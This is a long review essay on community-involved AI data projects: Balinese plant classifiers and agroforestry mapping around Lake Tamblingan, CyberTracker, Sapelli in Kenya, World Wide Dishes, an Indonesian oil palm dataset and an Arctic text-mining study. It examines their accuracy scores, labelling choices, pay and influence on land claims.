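Bali-26 shows plants one at a time, so in the follow-up Böhlen and colleagues tested whether four object detectors worked on more natural scenes. Object detectors can identify several things in one picture. The researchers trained them on 94 images of each plant, with boxes drawn by hand around the relevant parts. They then scored each detector by comparing the names it returned for a picture with the plants in it.

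The detectors had F1 scores of 0.21 to 0.41 on forest scenes with at least two of the plants. Böhlen and colleagues conclude that no single detector could reliably identify different plants growing together. But the detectors scored only 0.35 to 0.43 on images with a single plant, so tangled vegetation doesn't fully explain the low scores. The small number of training images with bounding boxes may also have lowered them.

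The team then combined the four detectors' predictions by vote, using several images from the same video. In a 19-second clip of cacao and banana, both plants got enough votes to make the final list, although the best single detector had found only the banana. But sugar palm, which was not prominent in the scene, got the most votes. One clip isn't enough to tell how often voting helps, and detectors trained on the same images are likely to share some mistakes.

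Mixed vegetation is still difficult for much better models. In a 2026 competition, teams had to name every species in photographs of half-metre squares of ground in southwestern Europe. *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval* (Erten, Gustineli and Cheung, 2026) describes the system that came third, with an F1 score of 0.44. The best entry of 2024 scored 0.29. The system had to choose from 7,806 species, so its score isn't comparable with those from Bali. A lack of data for the region can hardly explain the result, because the system had about 1.4 million training pictures, though nearly all of them showed a single plant.

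### Names without uses

A classifier trained on Bali-26 can recognise snake fruit on a market stall, but not that the fruit is for sale, because no label records the setting. Böhlen and Sujarwo wanted to add labels that would distinguish, for example, a banana eaten as everyday food from one offered in the *Panca Yadnya*, a group of Balinese Hindu rituals. A photograph might show that difference, but it would not show which illness a root treats or why a family values a particular tree.

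Much of this could have come from interviews. The team filmed one with Made Darmaja, who keeps a forest garden in Kerta village. Darmaja has no formal training in farming, but keeps pests under control while leaving room for the bees that pollinate the fruit trees. The garden also has chickens, cattle and a catfish pond. Catch and Release turned the interview into text and let the researchers search for a word and jump to the moment Darmaja said it.

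The researchers never found a way to combine this information with the image classifiers. They note that other scientists had identified plankton more accurately by adding measurements to the images, but a plant's ritual importance is not a measurement. Like Mead and Bateson, the project recorded both pictures and an explanation, but it kept the two separate.

A simpler solution would have been to search the interviews for the plant name the classifier gave and play the parts that mentioned it. The model would not have learned anything about rituals or medicine, but a young person who photographed an unfamiliar plant could have heard a local grower explain how to use it, if the classifier had identified it correctly.

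The labels could also have followed more of the distinctions that local people make. In *Machine learning recovers folk classification of Banisteriopsis caapi from herbarium leaves*, Biazatti, Bambil and colleagues (2026) did this with the vine used to make ayahuasca, a psychoactive drink from the Amazon. They trained models to sort images of dried leaves into folk types, most of which botanists place in a single species. The best model got about 70 per cent right. The study had only 47 plants, so the models might do worse on vines from elsewhere, but it shows that a dataset's categories can be finer than species.

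### What the project still depended on

Böhlen and Sujarwo kept costs low by publishing their code and using second-hand business laptops with a free operating system. They could not remove their dependence on ImageNet. They give no separate scores for the networks trained only on Balinese images, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy a project would lose without ImageNet. They expected a larger collection to make it easier to avoid ImageNet, but the detectors in the follow-up also started from a version trained on COCO, another western collection.

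The software also relied on a commercial speech service. The researchers cut the audio into pieces too short for the company to charge for, so the service was free as long as the company kept the same rules. Open-source software has since become a more realistic alternative, and *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) covers more than 1,600 languages, but it may not work well in a noisy forest. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) tested leading systems on real YouTube conversations in languages including Indonesian and found that they still performed badly.

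The researchers and their ethnobotany expert chose the plants before they contacted the growers, who could suggest where to film. A list drawn up by the growers might have included plants or categories that the researchers had not considered. Remote experts made the final decision on labels, which made sense for telling one bamboo species from another.

Böhlen and Sujarwo admitted that the system fell short of their intentions, and suggested using parts of it in schools and giving communities more influence over the scope of such projects. They had hoped to help counter the loss of plant knowledge among young Balinese, but they report no test of whether anyone learned from the system. They also report no test of whether the growers found it useful, and the clearest benefit to the growers was the payment.

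### Leaving out the map

The growers' videos included location data, but Böhlen and Sujarwo did not use it and gave Catch and Release no mapping function because they feared the data would be misused. Some traditional villages in Bali have rules that protect rare and useful plants, but other people might use the software where no such rules exist.

This safeguard is only partial, because anyone can add a map to open-source software and the locations remain in the original videos. The danger was fairly small for Bali-26 itself, since most of its plants, such as mango and papaya, are common crops.

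Leaving out locations also means that researchers can't use the data to tell which plants are disappearing from which parts of the island. The team soon did use some locations, when Böhlen, Liu and colleagues (2021) combined plant records from the ground with satellite data to study how people in Bali used their land and how tourism affected that use.

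## Mapping agroforestry with an Indigenous community in Bali

After Bali-26, Böhlen moved from pictures of single plants to satellite images of whole plots. Between 2022 and 2024, Böhlen and other researchers worked with two local organisations to map agroforestry in the Alas Mertajati, a highland forest around Lake Tamblingan in central Bali, and on the farmland near it.

Three studies came out of this work. *Who Speaks for the Forest?* (Böhlen, Liu and Iryadi, 2022) mapped the area without a class for agroforestry. *Agroforestry in the Alas Mertajati of Bali, Indonesia* (Liu, Iryadi and Böhlen, 2023) added that class. *GeoAI in resource-constrained environments* (Sughiarta, Kurnianingsih and colleagues, 2024) compared several models and assessed which a small organisation could realistically use.

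### A forest with two claimants

The Dalem Tamblingan, an Indigenous community of about 20,000 people in four villages, claim the forest as ancestral land. As Harris (2024) explains in *Conservation is who we are*, they want the government to recognise a customary territory of 6,991 hectares. Forest covers 1,298 hectares of it, and the other 5,693 are rice paddies, mixed plantations and villages. Both the community and the government say they are protecting the forest, which the government regards as state land and made part of a nature tourism park in 1996.

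The community's elders say that their ancestors moved out of the forest in the 14th century to avoid damaging it, and that people may now farm only outside it. Residents also opposed a company's plan for a restaurant and water park, first in 2008 and again in 2012, according to *The Long Road of the Desa Adat in Managing the Life Source* (Septiari, 2026). The company still has a permit for 20.3 hectares of the park until 2037, although the official in charge says it is not operating.

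Sughiarta and colleagues see active agroforestry plots as a sign that traditional, sustainable farming continues, and think that documenting them would strengthen the community's case with local government and international agencies. This view of the plots is reasonable because the varied roots help the soil hold water and resist erosion, and farmers with several crops can adjust when the rains change. In the Alas Mertajati, farmers also typically give the clove trees on such plots only animal manure. But a map can show only that a plot exists, not who tends it, for how long, or what they spray on it.

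The community says people can make a living without clearing the forest, and agroforestry outside the forest supports that account. Agroforestry deep inside it would count against the account, because the elders say nobody farms there. A map that wrongly shows agroforestry there could therefore hurt the community it was meant to help.

### Category lists made for other landscapes

Indonesia's mapping agency has no official land-cover class for agroforestry. In 2018 the government began combining its many separate maps of land use and land rights into one database. With a single reference map, a missing class is a more serious problem because officials are less likely to consult another map that might include it. Böhlen, Liu and Iryadi say the most significant issue in their project is that Indonesia's formal categories leave out local knowledge and interests.

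Foreign land-cover lists don't fill the gap. Sughiarta and colleagues criticise CORINE, the European Union's land-cover inventory, for concentrating on European landscapes and lacking detail on tropical rainforest and desert. CORINE does have a class called "agro-forestry areas", but it is of no use in Bali because it was written for places such as the wooded pastures of Spain and Portugal, where crops or grazing animals share land with scattered trees. CORINE also leaves out anything smaller than 25 hectares, while plots in the Alas Mertajati range from a fraction of a hectare to a little over five.

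The Functional Map of the World, a dataset for training models to recognise land use from satellite images, has 63 categories, including three airport features and seven kinds of energy facility. The list is sensible for finding infrastructure, but it becomes a problem when developers use it to build general models, as the makers of SatMAE, a large satellite-image model, did.

The Balinese have different words for these plots. An *abian* is a field some distance from the house, a *kebon* is a garden close to it, and a *telajakan* is a green strip directly beside it. The researchers merge them into a single class, "agroforestry", which is better than having no class but coarser than the local vocabulary.

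### How the team made its labels

The researchers' main partner was the Wisnu foundation, a non-governmental organisation founded in 1993 that has mapped 28 traditional villages by hand. They also worked with BRASTI, the community's youth organisation, which grew out of an earlier project where villagers mapped their own territory. The researchers revised the land-cover categories with both groups.

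In the first study, the team looked for recognisable features in satellite images and on Google Earth. Where they were unsure, they paid local people to film the place and upload the video. One visit showed that people were using an area of "open land" near the forest as a temporary campsite, which the team could not have learned from an image.

The researchers then drew polygons around known examples of each category, with help from a specialist in tropical remote sensing at Indonesia's national research agency. They confirmed many of the polygons in the field. For each polygon, a program picked pixels at random and recorded the average and spread of their brightness in every band (a range of colour or infrared light that the satellite measures). These figures were the training examples for the simpler models.

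Agroforestry is difficult to map from satellite images in Bali. Clouds can hide a site for weeks, even though the satellites pass over every day. A rice paddy may be bright green one month and bare the next, so the team treated paddies at different stages as separate classes. Paddies and grassland look almost the same in red, green and blue light, and only the near-infrared band helped to separate them.

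Liu and colleagues settled on 15 to 20 samples per category by trial and error, although their published results list only 12 for mixed forest. They found that adding samples to improve one category often made another worse. They also say they stopped at 20 to prevent overfitting, which is puzzling because more varied examples usually reduce overfitting.

With so few samples, each label matters a lot, and people sometimes disagreed on them. In January 2023 the field team collected close to 100 samples with a local expert. Several times they relabeled a plot from agroforestry to mixed forest or mixed garden, and Wisnu and the researchers then reviewed the samples and relabeled some again. Mixed gardens and agroforestry plots can contain the same plants and differ only by degree, with gardens usually tidier, more intensively managed and nearer a large road.

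Liu and colleagues don't report how often the experts disagreed. If the experts disagreed on three of 15 agroforestry samples, a fifth of the reference answers for that class would be in doubt, and a model with a perfect score would only have matched the person who made the final decision. One remedy would be to record every expert's answer and score the model separately on the samples where they all agreed.

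### Three models and their scores

Sughiarta and colleagues compared three methods on eight-band images with pixels about three metres across. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts the samples by a series of simple tests. A support vector machine finds the boundaries that separate the categories by the widest margin. A U-Net is a neural network that takes a small patch of the image and assigns a category to each pixel in it, so it can use the pattern around a pixel as well as its colour.

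The table gives their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The figures for paddies and gardens are averages across growing stages.

| Land cover | Random forest | Support vector machine | U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clove plantation | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Mixed forest | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Rice paddy | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Mixed garden | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Agroforestry | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

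Agroforestry was the hardest class for all three. A clove plantation has one main crop, so its samples resemble one another, but two agroforestry plots may have almost no plants in common.

The U-Net scored highest, but Sughiarta and colleagues think it probably overestimates the area of agroforestry. They fed the image to the network in square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. At three metres a pixel, each patch is 48 metres wide and covers 0.23 hectares, which is larger than some of the plots they saw in the field. A patch over a small plot therefore includes some of the adjacent forest or garden, and the network may label that land as agroforestry too. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since a U-Net labels each pixel individually and can in principle draw a boundary inside a patch.

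An F1 score of 0.82 does not rule out a large overestimate. Suppose that the network finds all the real agroforestry, so that its recall is 1. Its precision would then have to be about 0.69:

F1 = 2 × 0.695 × 1 ÷ (0.695 + 1) = 0.82

Only 69.5 of every 100 hectares the map marks as agroforestry would be agroforestry, so it would overstate the area by 44 per cent. If precision and recall were swapped, the F1 score would be the same, but the map would miss 30 per cent of the agroforestry and include no other land. Estimating the area requires both precision and recall, but Sughiarta and colleagues give only the F1 score.

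The score also covers only labelled places, so it does not drop if the network wrongly marks an unlabelled stretch of forest as agroforestry. Sughiarta and colleagues do not say how they separated training data from test data. If neighbouring patches from one polygon ended up in both, the scores could be too high, as with the video frames in Bali-26.

### Rice paddies on a sacred lake

The researchers retrained the support vector machine each time they revised their samples, and they published the scores for 13 versions. Version 11 seemed the best at first, but its map showed rice paddies along the southern and eastern shores of Lake Tamblingan, where there are none. Grasses grow in the shallows there, and from above they look much like a flooded paddy.

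These pixels are only a few of the map's many errors, but to the Dalem Tamblingan they suggest that someone is growing food commercially on land that people have venerated since the tenth century. The team added samples around the lake, which visibly reduced the number of false paddies in version 13.

| F1 score | Version 11 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agroforestry | 0.603 | 0.619 |
| Rice paddies | 0.796 | 0.771 |

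The score for agroforestry rose slightly and the score for rice fell. Version 13 has the highest agroforestry score and the lowest rice score of the 13 versions, but the changes are small compared with the swings between other versions. Version 12, for example, scored only 0.509 for agroforestry. The versions are also different sets of labelled places, so the researchers may not have scored them against the same reference answers. If they didn't, a difference of 0.016 means very little.

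The 2023 study's scores for "mixed forest" match the 2024 study's scores for one kind of mixed garden, with both the random forest and the support vector machine. One of the studies probably mislabels them. This doesn't affect the scores for agroforestry or rice, but anyone who reuses the mixed forest results should check them against the published data.

### Choosing which errors to avoid

The researchers tried to get the best scores they could, but let Wisnu and BRASTI choose the final map. This required maps that were easier to read. The early maps showed water in blue and forest in green, and some partners had trouble telling them from photographs. The team then made separate maps for each category, in colours that didn't imitate nature.

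Liu and colleagues argue that when no version does well on every category, it is reasonable to consider the harm that different mistakes would do. As an invented example, suppose that one map has 20 false paddy pixels on the lakeshore and 100 in ordinary fields, and another has two on the lakeshore and 130 in ordinary fields. The first has fewer mistakes in total, 120 against 132. The second has 18 fewer at the lake but 30 more in ordinary fields, so it is better for anyone who thinks a mistake at the lake is at least 1.7 times as bad (30 ÷ 18) as one in an ordinary field. Every mapmaker faces choices like this, and picking the map with the highest average score treats all mistakes as equally bad.

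The Dalem Tamblingan are a party to a land dispute. Wisnu and BRASTI support their claim, and two of the 2024 study's authors work for Wisnu. If the community and its supporters choose the map, they may choose the one that helps their claim. Officials would have good reason to distrust a map made this way, even if it were accurate.

This objection isn't very strong in the case of the lake. Anyone can check whether the shore has rice or wild grass by walking there, and the correction made the map more accurate at that spot. The community's values determined which mistake the team fixed first, not what the team found. The objection would have been stronger if the shore had a real paddy and the partners had asked for a map without it. The same procedure could remove an embarrassing truth, and a reader who sees only the final map couldn't tell.

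Official maps aren't neutral either. They leave out agroforestry, and officials leave mistakes uncorrected. The government's map of streams in the Alas Mertajati dates from 2000. The researchers visited ten places on it in January 2023, during the rainy season. Two had no water, and several others seemed to have less than before. Ten places are too few to judge the whole map, but an official map that shows too much water is a serious problem on an island where hotels and farmers compete for scarce water.

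Researchers who rely on expert judgement can also pick a poor map. For the 2020 images in their first study, Böhlen and colleagues chose a map made by a support vector machine. Its average F1 score was 0.71, but its worst category scored only 0.20. A random forest averaged 0.72, with no category below 0.69. The researchers had good reason to look beyond the scores, but the map they chose showed rice paddies near Lake Buyan that a local expert confirmed were not there.

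It seems sound to let people choose which errors a map contains when the disputed places can be checked on the ground, the people choosing will bear the consequences, and the rejected versions remain available. The Bali project largely meets these conditions, since it published its data and the scores for all 13 versions, except that the forestry authorities, who run the park, had no say in the choice. That hardly matters for deciding how Wisnu should help villages, but if the map were meant for a court or a ministry, the team would do better to have somebody independent check a random sample of places, including some that the authorities pick. The agroforestry class scored only 0.62, which Liu and colleagues admit is low. They defend the map mainly as a precedent for showing this kind of farming at all, which is a good reason to publish it, but the score is too low for the map to settle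 a dispute over a particular plot.

### The Satlas trial

Sughiarta and colleagues also tried a model that others had already trained on SatlasPretrain, a large collection of satellite images with 137 classes. They applied it to eight sets of images of the study area from 2022 to 2024. The model easily found roads, large bodies of water, built-up areas, and general grass and shrubs, but it did not show rice paddies or agroforestry.

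Those are severe omissions for a map of central Bali. Sughiarta and colleagues worry about large models becoming the default because they expect such models to make different landscapes look alike, much as chatbots may be making people's writing more uniform. A ministry that uses a ready-made model could end up with a map of only roads, trees and grass, and nobody there would know that anything was missing.

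The trial doesn't show that a large model can't find these plots, because it differed from the team's own tests in several ways at once. Sughiarta and colleagues used the model without training it on any Balinese samples. They write that its original training did not cover paddies or agroforestry, although they also list rice and coffee among the crops in the underlying collection. And they gave it Sentinel-2 images, which are free but much coarser than the ones their own models used. Any of these differences could explain the failure.

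The most useful follow-up would be to train the team's own U-Net on the Sentinel-2 images. The studies repeatedly say that Sentinel-2 is too coarse for small agroforestry plots, which is likely given their size, but they report no score for agroforestry with those images. If the free images worked for plots of a hectare or more, Wisnu could monitor many of them without paying for sharper ones.

### Four methods for a small organisation

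Wisnu has expert mapmakers and interviewers but had not used AI before this project. It hopes that satellite maps will help it keep up with change in Bali, where roughly 1,000 hectares a year are converted to tourism. Sughiarta and colleagues tried four ways of working, all with the same labelled data. They describe the costs in words and give no prices.

| Method | What it needs | Main drawback |
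|---|---|---|
| Random forest in QGIS, a free mapping program | An old laptop and some outside advice | Few settings to change, and not suited to large datasets |
| Support vector machine in Cocktail, the team's own software | A rented cloud computer and a cheap server | Users have to type commands |
| The team's own U-Net (8 MB) | An ordinary computer, or a graphics processor for larger versions | Needs expertise, and more images cost more |
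| A large pretrained model (about 200 MB for Satlas, 400 MB for SatMAE) | Cloud computing, and eight specialised processors to fine-tune SatMAE | Categories chosen elsewhere |

The random forest is the cheapest method and the one Wisnu's staff can most easily run themselves. The researchers have taught some of them the skills in tutorials and online workshops. Sughiarta and colleagues say it gives a good first approximation of the main land-cover types, but it scored 0.22 for agroforestry, so it is nearly useless for the category that matters most to the project. Wisnu could use it to monitor clove plantations or mixed gardens, but would still need outside help to map agroforestry.

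Sughiarta and colleagues found that the support vector machine best combined accuracy and ease of use. It worked well with few samples, responded well to new ones, and let partners in different countries share settings and results. Moving finished maps from the cloud computer to cheaper storage also cut costs considerably. But typing commands puts off many people who aren't engineers, so in practice the remote researchers benefited most, and a simple menu might help Wisnu more than a better algorithm.

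The lasting costs are images and skilled staff. The sharper images come from Planet Labs, a commercial satellite company, and young people in Bali with technical skills can usually earn more in tourism than at a non-governmental organisation. The size of the large models is probably not the main obstacle. SatMAE is 400 megabytes, about the size of four minutes of high-definition phone video. The processors needed to fine-tune it came out in 2017, and renting similar computing power is now much less of a barrier than it was.

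Planet Labs also helped to fund all three studies. Microsoft supported the first, and Google supported the other two. The United States National Endowment for the Humanities contributed to the second. Planet Labs stands to gain from the conclusion that mapping agroforestry requires its images, which is another reason to compare them properly with Sentinel-2. The project is about working with few resources, but grants helped pay for it, so its methods are not as cheap as they seem. An organisation that used them without a grant would have to pay for the images itself.

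Sughiarta and colleagues suggest that organisations like Wisnu could pool their data or even sell it to large AI companies once those companies notice what their models are missing. Wisnu has something scarce to offer because villagers trust it and it knows the land. But selling would raise the question of who owns the villagers' knowledge, and a company might want the names and locations of plots, which the community may be reluctant to share.

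### Where the land claim stands

The community still had no legal recognition at the end of July 2026. It applied for recognition of its territory in 2019 and in 2021 proposed the Alas Mertajati to the environment ministry as a customary forest. According to Septiari, the ministry accepted the proposal but has never replied in writing. WGII's *Alas Mertajati*, an entry in a register of community-conserved land, lists 1,339 hectares as registered in June 2021, but such an entry doesn't change who legally controls the forest.

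The obstacle is the community's legal status. Before the ministry can recognise a customary forest, the local government must recognise the people who claim it. Bali's provincial rules recognise customary villages, but the Dalem Tamblingan are a single community spread over four villages and aren't registered as a customary village. Harris reports that the local authorities refused to sign the map of the community's territory for this reason. In late 2025 the organisation helping with their claim submitted a draft decree to the Buleleng regency, the district government. When Septiari wrote, the regency's legal department hadn't dealt with it. Getting local recognition can cost an Indonesian community up to 2 billion rupiah, or nearly $130,000.

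National policy has become somewhat more favourable. UN-REDD, the United Nations programme on forests and climate, reports that Indonesia has promised to recognise 1.4 million hectares of new customary forest by 2029. In October 2025 the Constitutional Court ruled that Indigenous communities may cultivate forest areas without a government permit (The Star, *Court in Jakarta allows indigenous peoples to cultivate forests*, 2025). The ruling may not help the Dalem Tamblingan much, since they don't want to cultivate the forest and are asking for the power to stop others from building in it. Eco-Business' *Indigenous groups push back against Indonesia's conservation law in court* describes a challenge to a 2024 law, which the petitioners argue lets the government turn ancestral land into conservation areas without consent. The Alas Mertajati has been a state park since 1996, so the outcome might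 matter more to communities whose land the government has not yet designated.

Harris and Septiari both describe the earlier map that villagers made themselves, which recorded the forest's plants and animals and became part of the application. Neither mentions the satellite maps. Those could still help if officials ever examine how the community uses its land, but so far the claim has stalled over whether the community counts as a legal body, which a more accurate map of agroforestry can't settle.

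## Other projects in which local people make or check the data

In the Balinese projects, local people filmed plants, corrected labels and chose a map, but outside researchers started the work and trained the models. Critics doubt that this sort of inclusion changes much. In *The Limits of Global Inclusion in AI Development*, Chan, Okolo and colleagues (2021) argue that people in the global south mostly take part in AI by collecting and labelling data for low pay, while companies and universities in the north design the systems and keep the profits. They cite Samasource, a labelling company that made $19 million in 2019 and paid its workers about $8 a day. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because they don't say how many workers there were or whether the $19 million was revenue or profit. They are more convincing when they argue that labellers often don't know what their labels are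 for, learn few technical skills and have no route into better jobs.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which a project looks fair because people took part, even if they had no influence. Much participation is unpaid work. For example, people who sort pictures to get past a website's security check are labelling them for a company. Other projects hold a workshop or two, and the designers can then ignore what they heard. Sloane and colleagues prefer long partnerships that benefit both sides. But a company makes money by selling the same product in many places at little extra cost, while a partnership takes time and money in each new place.

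### Icons for people who don't read

CyberTracker, one of the oldest projects, began in 1991, when !Nate Brahman, a tracker in the central Kalahari in Botswana, asked the independent researcher Louis Liebenberg for help. Fences had cut off the animals' migration routes, and Brahman's community could no longer live by hunting. They decided to look for ways to create jobs for trackers. *Smartphone Icon User Interface design for non-literate trackers* (Liebenberg, Steventon and colleagues, 2016) describes the tool that resulted. A tracker who can't read chooses icons on a handheld computer to record a species, its tracks and its behaviour, and the device adds the location.

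Two such trackers, Karel Benadie and James Minye, tested an early version in South Africa's Karoo National Park. Benadie had an idea about how rhinos feed. The two men gathered data that confirmed it and co-authored a scientific paper about it in 1999. Here local people chose the question as well as collecting the data.

CyberTracker records also showed a sharp drop in signs of gorillas, chimpanzees, bush pigs and duikers (small antelopes) during the Ebola outbreaks of 2001 to 2003 in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. Animals fell ill before each of five human outbreaks, and twice this gave health authorities some weeks' warning. Liebenberg and colleagues don't say how often animal signs dropped without a human outbreak, so it is hard to judge how reliable such warnings would be.

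The main obstacle was paying the trackers. In a 2001 pilot in the Kalahari, the tracker Karoha Langwane showed that he could collect data, view them on a map and recharge the equipment from a solar panel, but there was no money to keep paying trackers. A later project employed trackers there for three years with a sponsor's support. The CyberTracker software has lasted best where governments pay rangers' salaries. South Africa's Kruger National Park has used up to 120 devices on daily patrols, and in Australia Indigenous rangers helped to write the questions. Liebenberg and colleagues note that most citizen science relies on people with spare time and money, such as birdwatchers, and that few trackers have either. They make and promote CyberTracker, so their praise of it calls for some caution, but they had no reason to exaggerate the funding problem.

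The anthropologist Jerome Lewis developed a similar, icon-based app for the Mbendjele, an Indigenous forest people in the Congo Basin, to map the resources they wanted loggers to leave alone. The software and hardware were out of date by 2013, according to *Mapping Indigenous Territories in Africa* by Esri, a mapping company that supported the work. Lewis and colleagues at University College London then developed Sapelli, a more durable replacement. *Supporting collaboration with non-literate forest communities in the congo-basin* describes how researchers tested and repeatedly changed the screens with people in the rainforest who couldn't read. Sapelli also works without a signal. According to the Extreme Citizen Science group's *Sapelli*, the app stores records, checks from time to time for a connection, and sends the records in compressed form to a server or another phone when it finds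 one.

Davies, Haklay and colleagues (2023) describe a 2019 trial of Sapelli in Elgeyo-Marakwet County in *Supporting the capacities and knowledge of smallholder farmers in Kenya*. The researchers wanted to record what farmers knew, and let 15 farmers, working with agricultural advisers, decide what to report. The farmers sorted 33 crops and other plants into six groups and chose pictures with captions in Kiswahili. Six of the farmers, five men and one woman, then received a smartphone, training and four months of airtime, but apparently no wages. They made 534 records, each with a location, a crop, its stage of growth and any problem, and an optional photograph or voice message.

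These records contain much of what a plant photograph lacks, and they show how much farms differ. One farmer's most frequent entries were mango and sweet potato, while another's were maize and beans or bananas. But the records can't show how common a problem is. Farmers mentioned one in 95 per cent of them, probably because they used the app mainly to report problems. Davies and colleagues call the data a proof of concept. The farmers liked the app but wanted to see and comment on each other's records, which the pilot didn't allow. They could also read the captions, so the pilot didn't test Sapelli with people who can't read.

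Nobody trained a model on the Kenyan records, which averaged 17 per crop, too few to train one from scratch. Nakalembe's helmet cameras, also in western Kenya, produced far more examples, but each was labeled only with a crop name.

### Unpaid work behind a food dataset

World Wide Dishes asks people to describe food from their own region. A South African researcher at the University of Oxford started it in 2023 and invited others, many from African AI networks, to co-lead it (Hall, Dalal and colleagues, 2025, *The Human Labour of Data Work*). The organisers wrote the form, and people in focus groups suggested further questions about local customs. Contributors gave each dish's name, ingredients, utensils, usual time of day and links to special occasions.

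By the end of April 2024 the dataset had 765 dishes from 106 countries, with names in 131 languages. It had only 372 images, 71 of them from contributors' own collections. Four people contributed Algeria's 85 dishes and one person contributed all 33 from the Philippines, so the entries for a country may describe the cooking of a few families. The organisers refused to rule on which version of a dish was correct or where a dish came from. This protects unusual but correct answers, but it makes mistakes harder to spot.

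Most of the work took place outside the form. "Community ambassadors" recruited friends and relatives, ran help sessions and managed WhatsApp groups. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, where contributors couldn't get online, an ambassador filled in the form for them. Ambassadors also warned that people could read the university's consent form in their own language but not understand it, and the organisers then produced a shorter one. Contributors rang their mothers and grandmothers for details they couldn't find on the web. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) calls people in the ambassadors' position "brokers" and studies how they manage the unequal power between data scientists and everyone else.

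Unlike the Balinese growers, contributors were unpaid, because the project had no funds to pay them. Some ambassadors felt uneasy about asking friends to work for nothing. Hall and colleagues don't report the hours, but at a rough guess, pay would have been affordable. If each dish took two hours, paying $5 an hour for all 765 dishes would have cost $7,650, plus the expense of sending small sums to dozens of countries.

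The evidence about this labour comes from nine of the organisers, all co-authors of the paper, who wrote or recorded their reflections some months later in response to a colleague's questions. The organisers knew the work well, but nobody asked a sample of the contributors whether they thought the arrangement was fair. The team built the dataset to test existing models, so researchers can use it to find gaps in the models' coverage of food, but Hall and colleagues do not report that it improved any model.

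### Oil palm in Indonesia

The Lacuna Fund pays for training data about people and places that existing datasets neglect. With the German agency GIZ, it supported a land-cover dataset for the Indonesian provinces of Riau and West Sulawesi, which Wafiq, Cutter and colleagues (2025) present in *An Open Benchmark Dataset for GeoAI Foundation Models for Oil Palm Mapping*. The team was only partly local, with members from two Indonesian universities, a forestry organisation in Bangkok and an American mapping company. The researchers chose the categories, and interpreters they had trained through a university internship scheme then outlined every patch of land in selected squares on satellite images. Wafiq and colleagues don't say what the interpreters earned.

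The dataset has 52,225 outlined patches in 15 categories. They cover 259,991 hectares, about 60 per cent of which is oil palm. Thirty students checked a random sample of plots against very sharp satellite images, and the labels were right in 83 per cent of cases. This figure seems to measure the quality of the labels, because Wafiq and colleagues describe no trained model, although their title mentions foundation models. The F1 scores in the table follow from their published counts.

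| Land cover | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil palm | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Natural forest | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Shrubland | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Other cropland | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Nearly half of the checked plots were oil palm, which raises the average accuracy. On the other plots, only 71 per cent of the labels were right. "Other cropland" combines rubber, cacao, coconut, rice and other fields, and fewer than a quarter of the plots with that label belonged there. Wafiq and colleagues suspect confusion with young oil palm and with mixed smallholder agroforestry, for which their list has no category.

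For only some areas, local partners supplied photographs, GPS points and maps made with residents, and the published check used images alone. Two students looking at similar images may both mistake shaded cacao for forest, whereas a farmer could have said what was growing on each plot. A model trained on this dataset will probably detect oil palm well but smallholders' other crops poorly. Cacao, which the EU's deforestation rule also covers, makes up 0.2 per cent of the mapped area.

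The Fund has also tried to make its datasets last. It helped pay for the Local Development Research Institute's *AI Training Dataset Sustainability Toolkit*, which advises grantees on where to host their data and how to get others to use them.

### Searching papers that already exist

Researchers have published a good deal of Indigenous knowledge, but much of it is hard to find in long reports. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) used language software to search for it in 417 public documents about the Canadian Arctic, totaling about 31,000 pages.

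The researchers developed the categories with Inuit partners, including the Kitikmeot Heritage Society, with which their group had worked for over a decade. The work began in January 2024 at a workshop on muskox genetics in Cambridge Bay, Nunavut, and continued online and by phone until December 2025. The nine categories cover food, health and land, as well as subjects a biologist would probably omit, such as governance and the people who hold the knowledge. The Inuit partners defined terms in their own way and wanted elders to get credit for new words in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect.

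One program picked out more than 100,000 names and terms, such as communities, organisations and places. An expert checked a fifth of them and accepted 94.87 per cent. Another program looked for sentences close in meaning to one of 11 themes, including whether a text presents Indigenous people as contributing knowledge or merely as affected by events. Three experts checked 105 of its roughly 6,500 matches and found 68, or 65 per cent, in the right category. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be from 56 to 74 per cent.

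Azin and colleagues describe the accuracy as high, but this is fair only for the names. A program can correctly mark "Elders" as a term for knowledge holders without finding anything an elder knows. Neither figure includes what the programs missed. A third tool, based on a language model, produced over 64,000 extracts. Azin and colleagues give no accuracy figure for these, and they noticed that the tool had invented or misattributed some connections.

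The experts were two professors and a doctoral student who work closely with Indigenous communities. Inuit partners have shaped the categories but have not yet judged the results. Azin and colleagues plan to have community members check the results next, and hope eventually to use the results to build a chatbot. The method also can't find what researchers never published, such as the knowledge of the many Amazonian groups missing from Cámara-Leret and colleagues' collection.

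### Rewards for sharing data

Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the missing data layer and a potential solution* that Latin America has too few datasets partly because nobody gains by publishing them. Those that exist are scattered and hard to find, so few people use them, which gives others even less reason to publish. The team has put online a first version of the DataHub, a shared index that sorts datasets by task, then subject, then language and regional variety (for example, transcription, then medicine, then Río de la Plata Spanish).

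Contributors get visibility, credit for the dataset and recognition for their institution. These benefits might persuade a university department to contribute, but a farmer gains little from being known to AI researchers. The team also wants funders to require publication and universities to count datasets towards promotion, which would also reward institutions. Sorting datasets by language works better for speech data than for data about plants. One of the team's examples is a pest-recognition model that fails in Argentina because it was trained on data from European or North American farms. A collection of Argentine pests might be no more useful in Mexico, although people in both countries speak Spanish.

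The proposal has no results yet. It leaves open who gets credit when one group improves another's dataset, and who decides when a community objects to how a dataset represents it.

### How far the projects answer the criticism

| Project | Who chose the question and categories | Who collected or checked | Pay | Model improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTracker | Trackers and a researcher set the aim; some rangers wrote questions | Trackers and rangers | Wages, while funding lasted | Not its purpose |
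| Sapelli in Kenya | Researchers set the aim; farmers and advisers chose the categories | Six farmers | Phones and airtime | No model trained |
| World Wide Dishes | Organisers, with questions added by focus groups | Volunteers | None | None reported |
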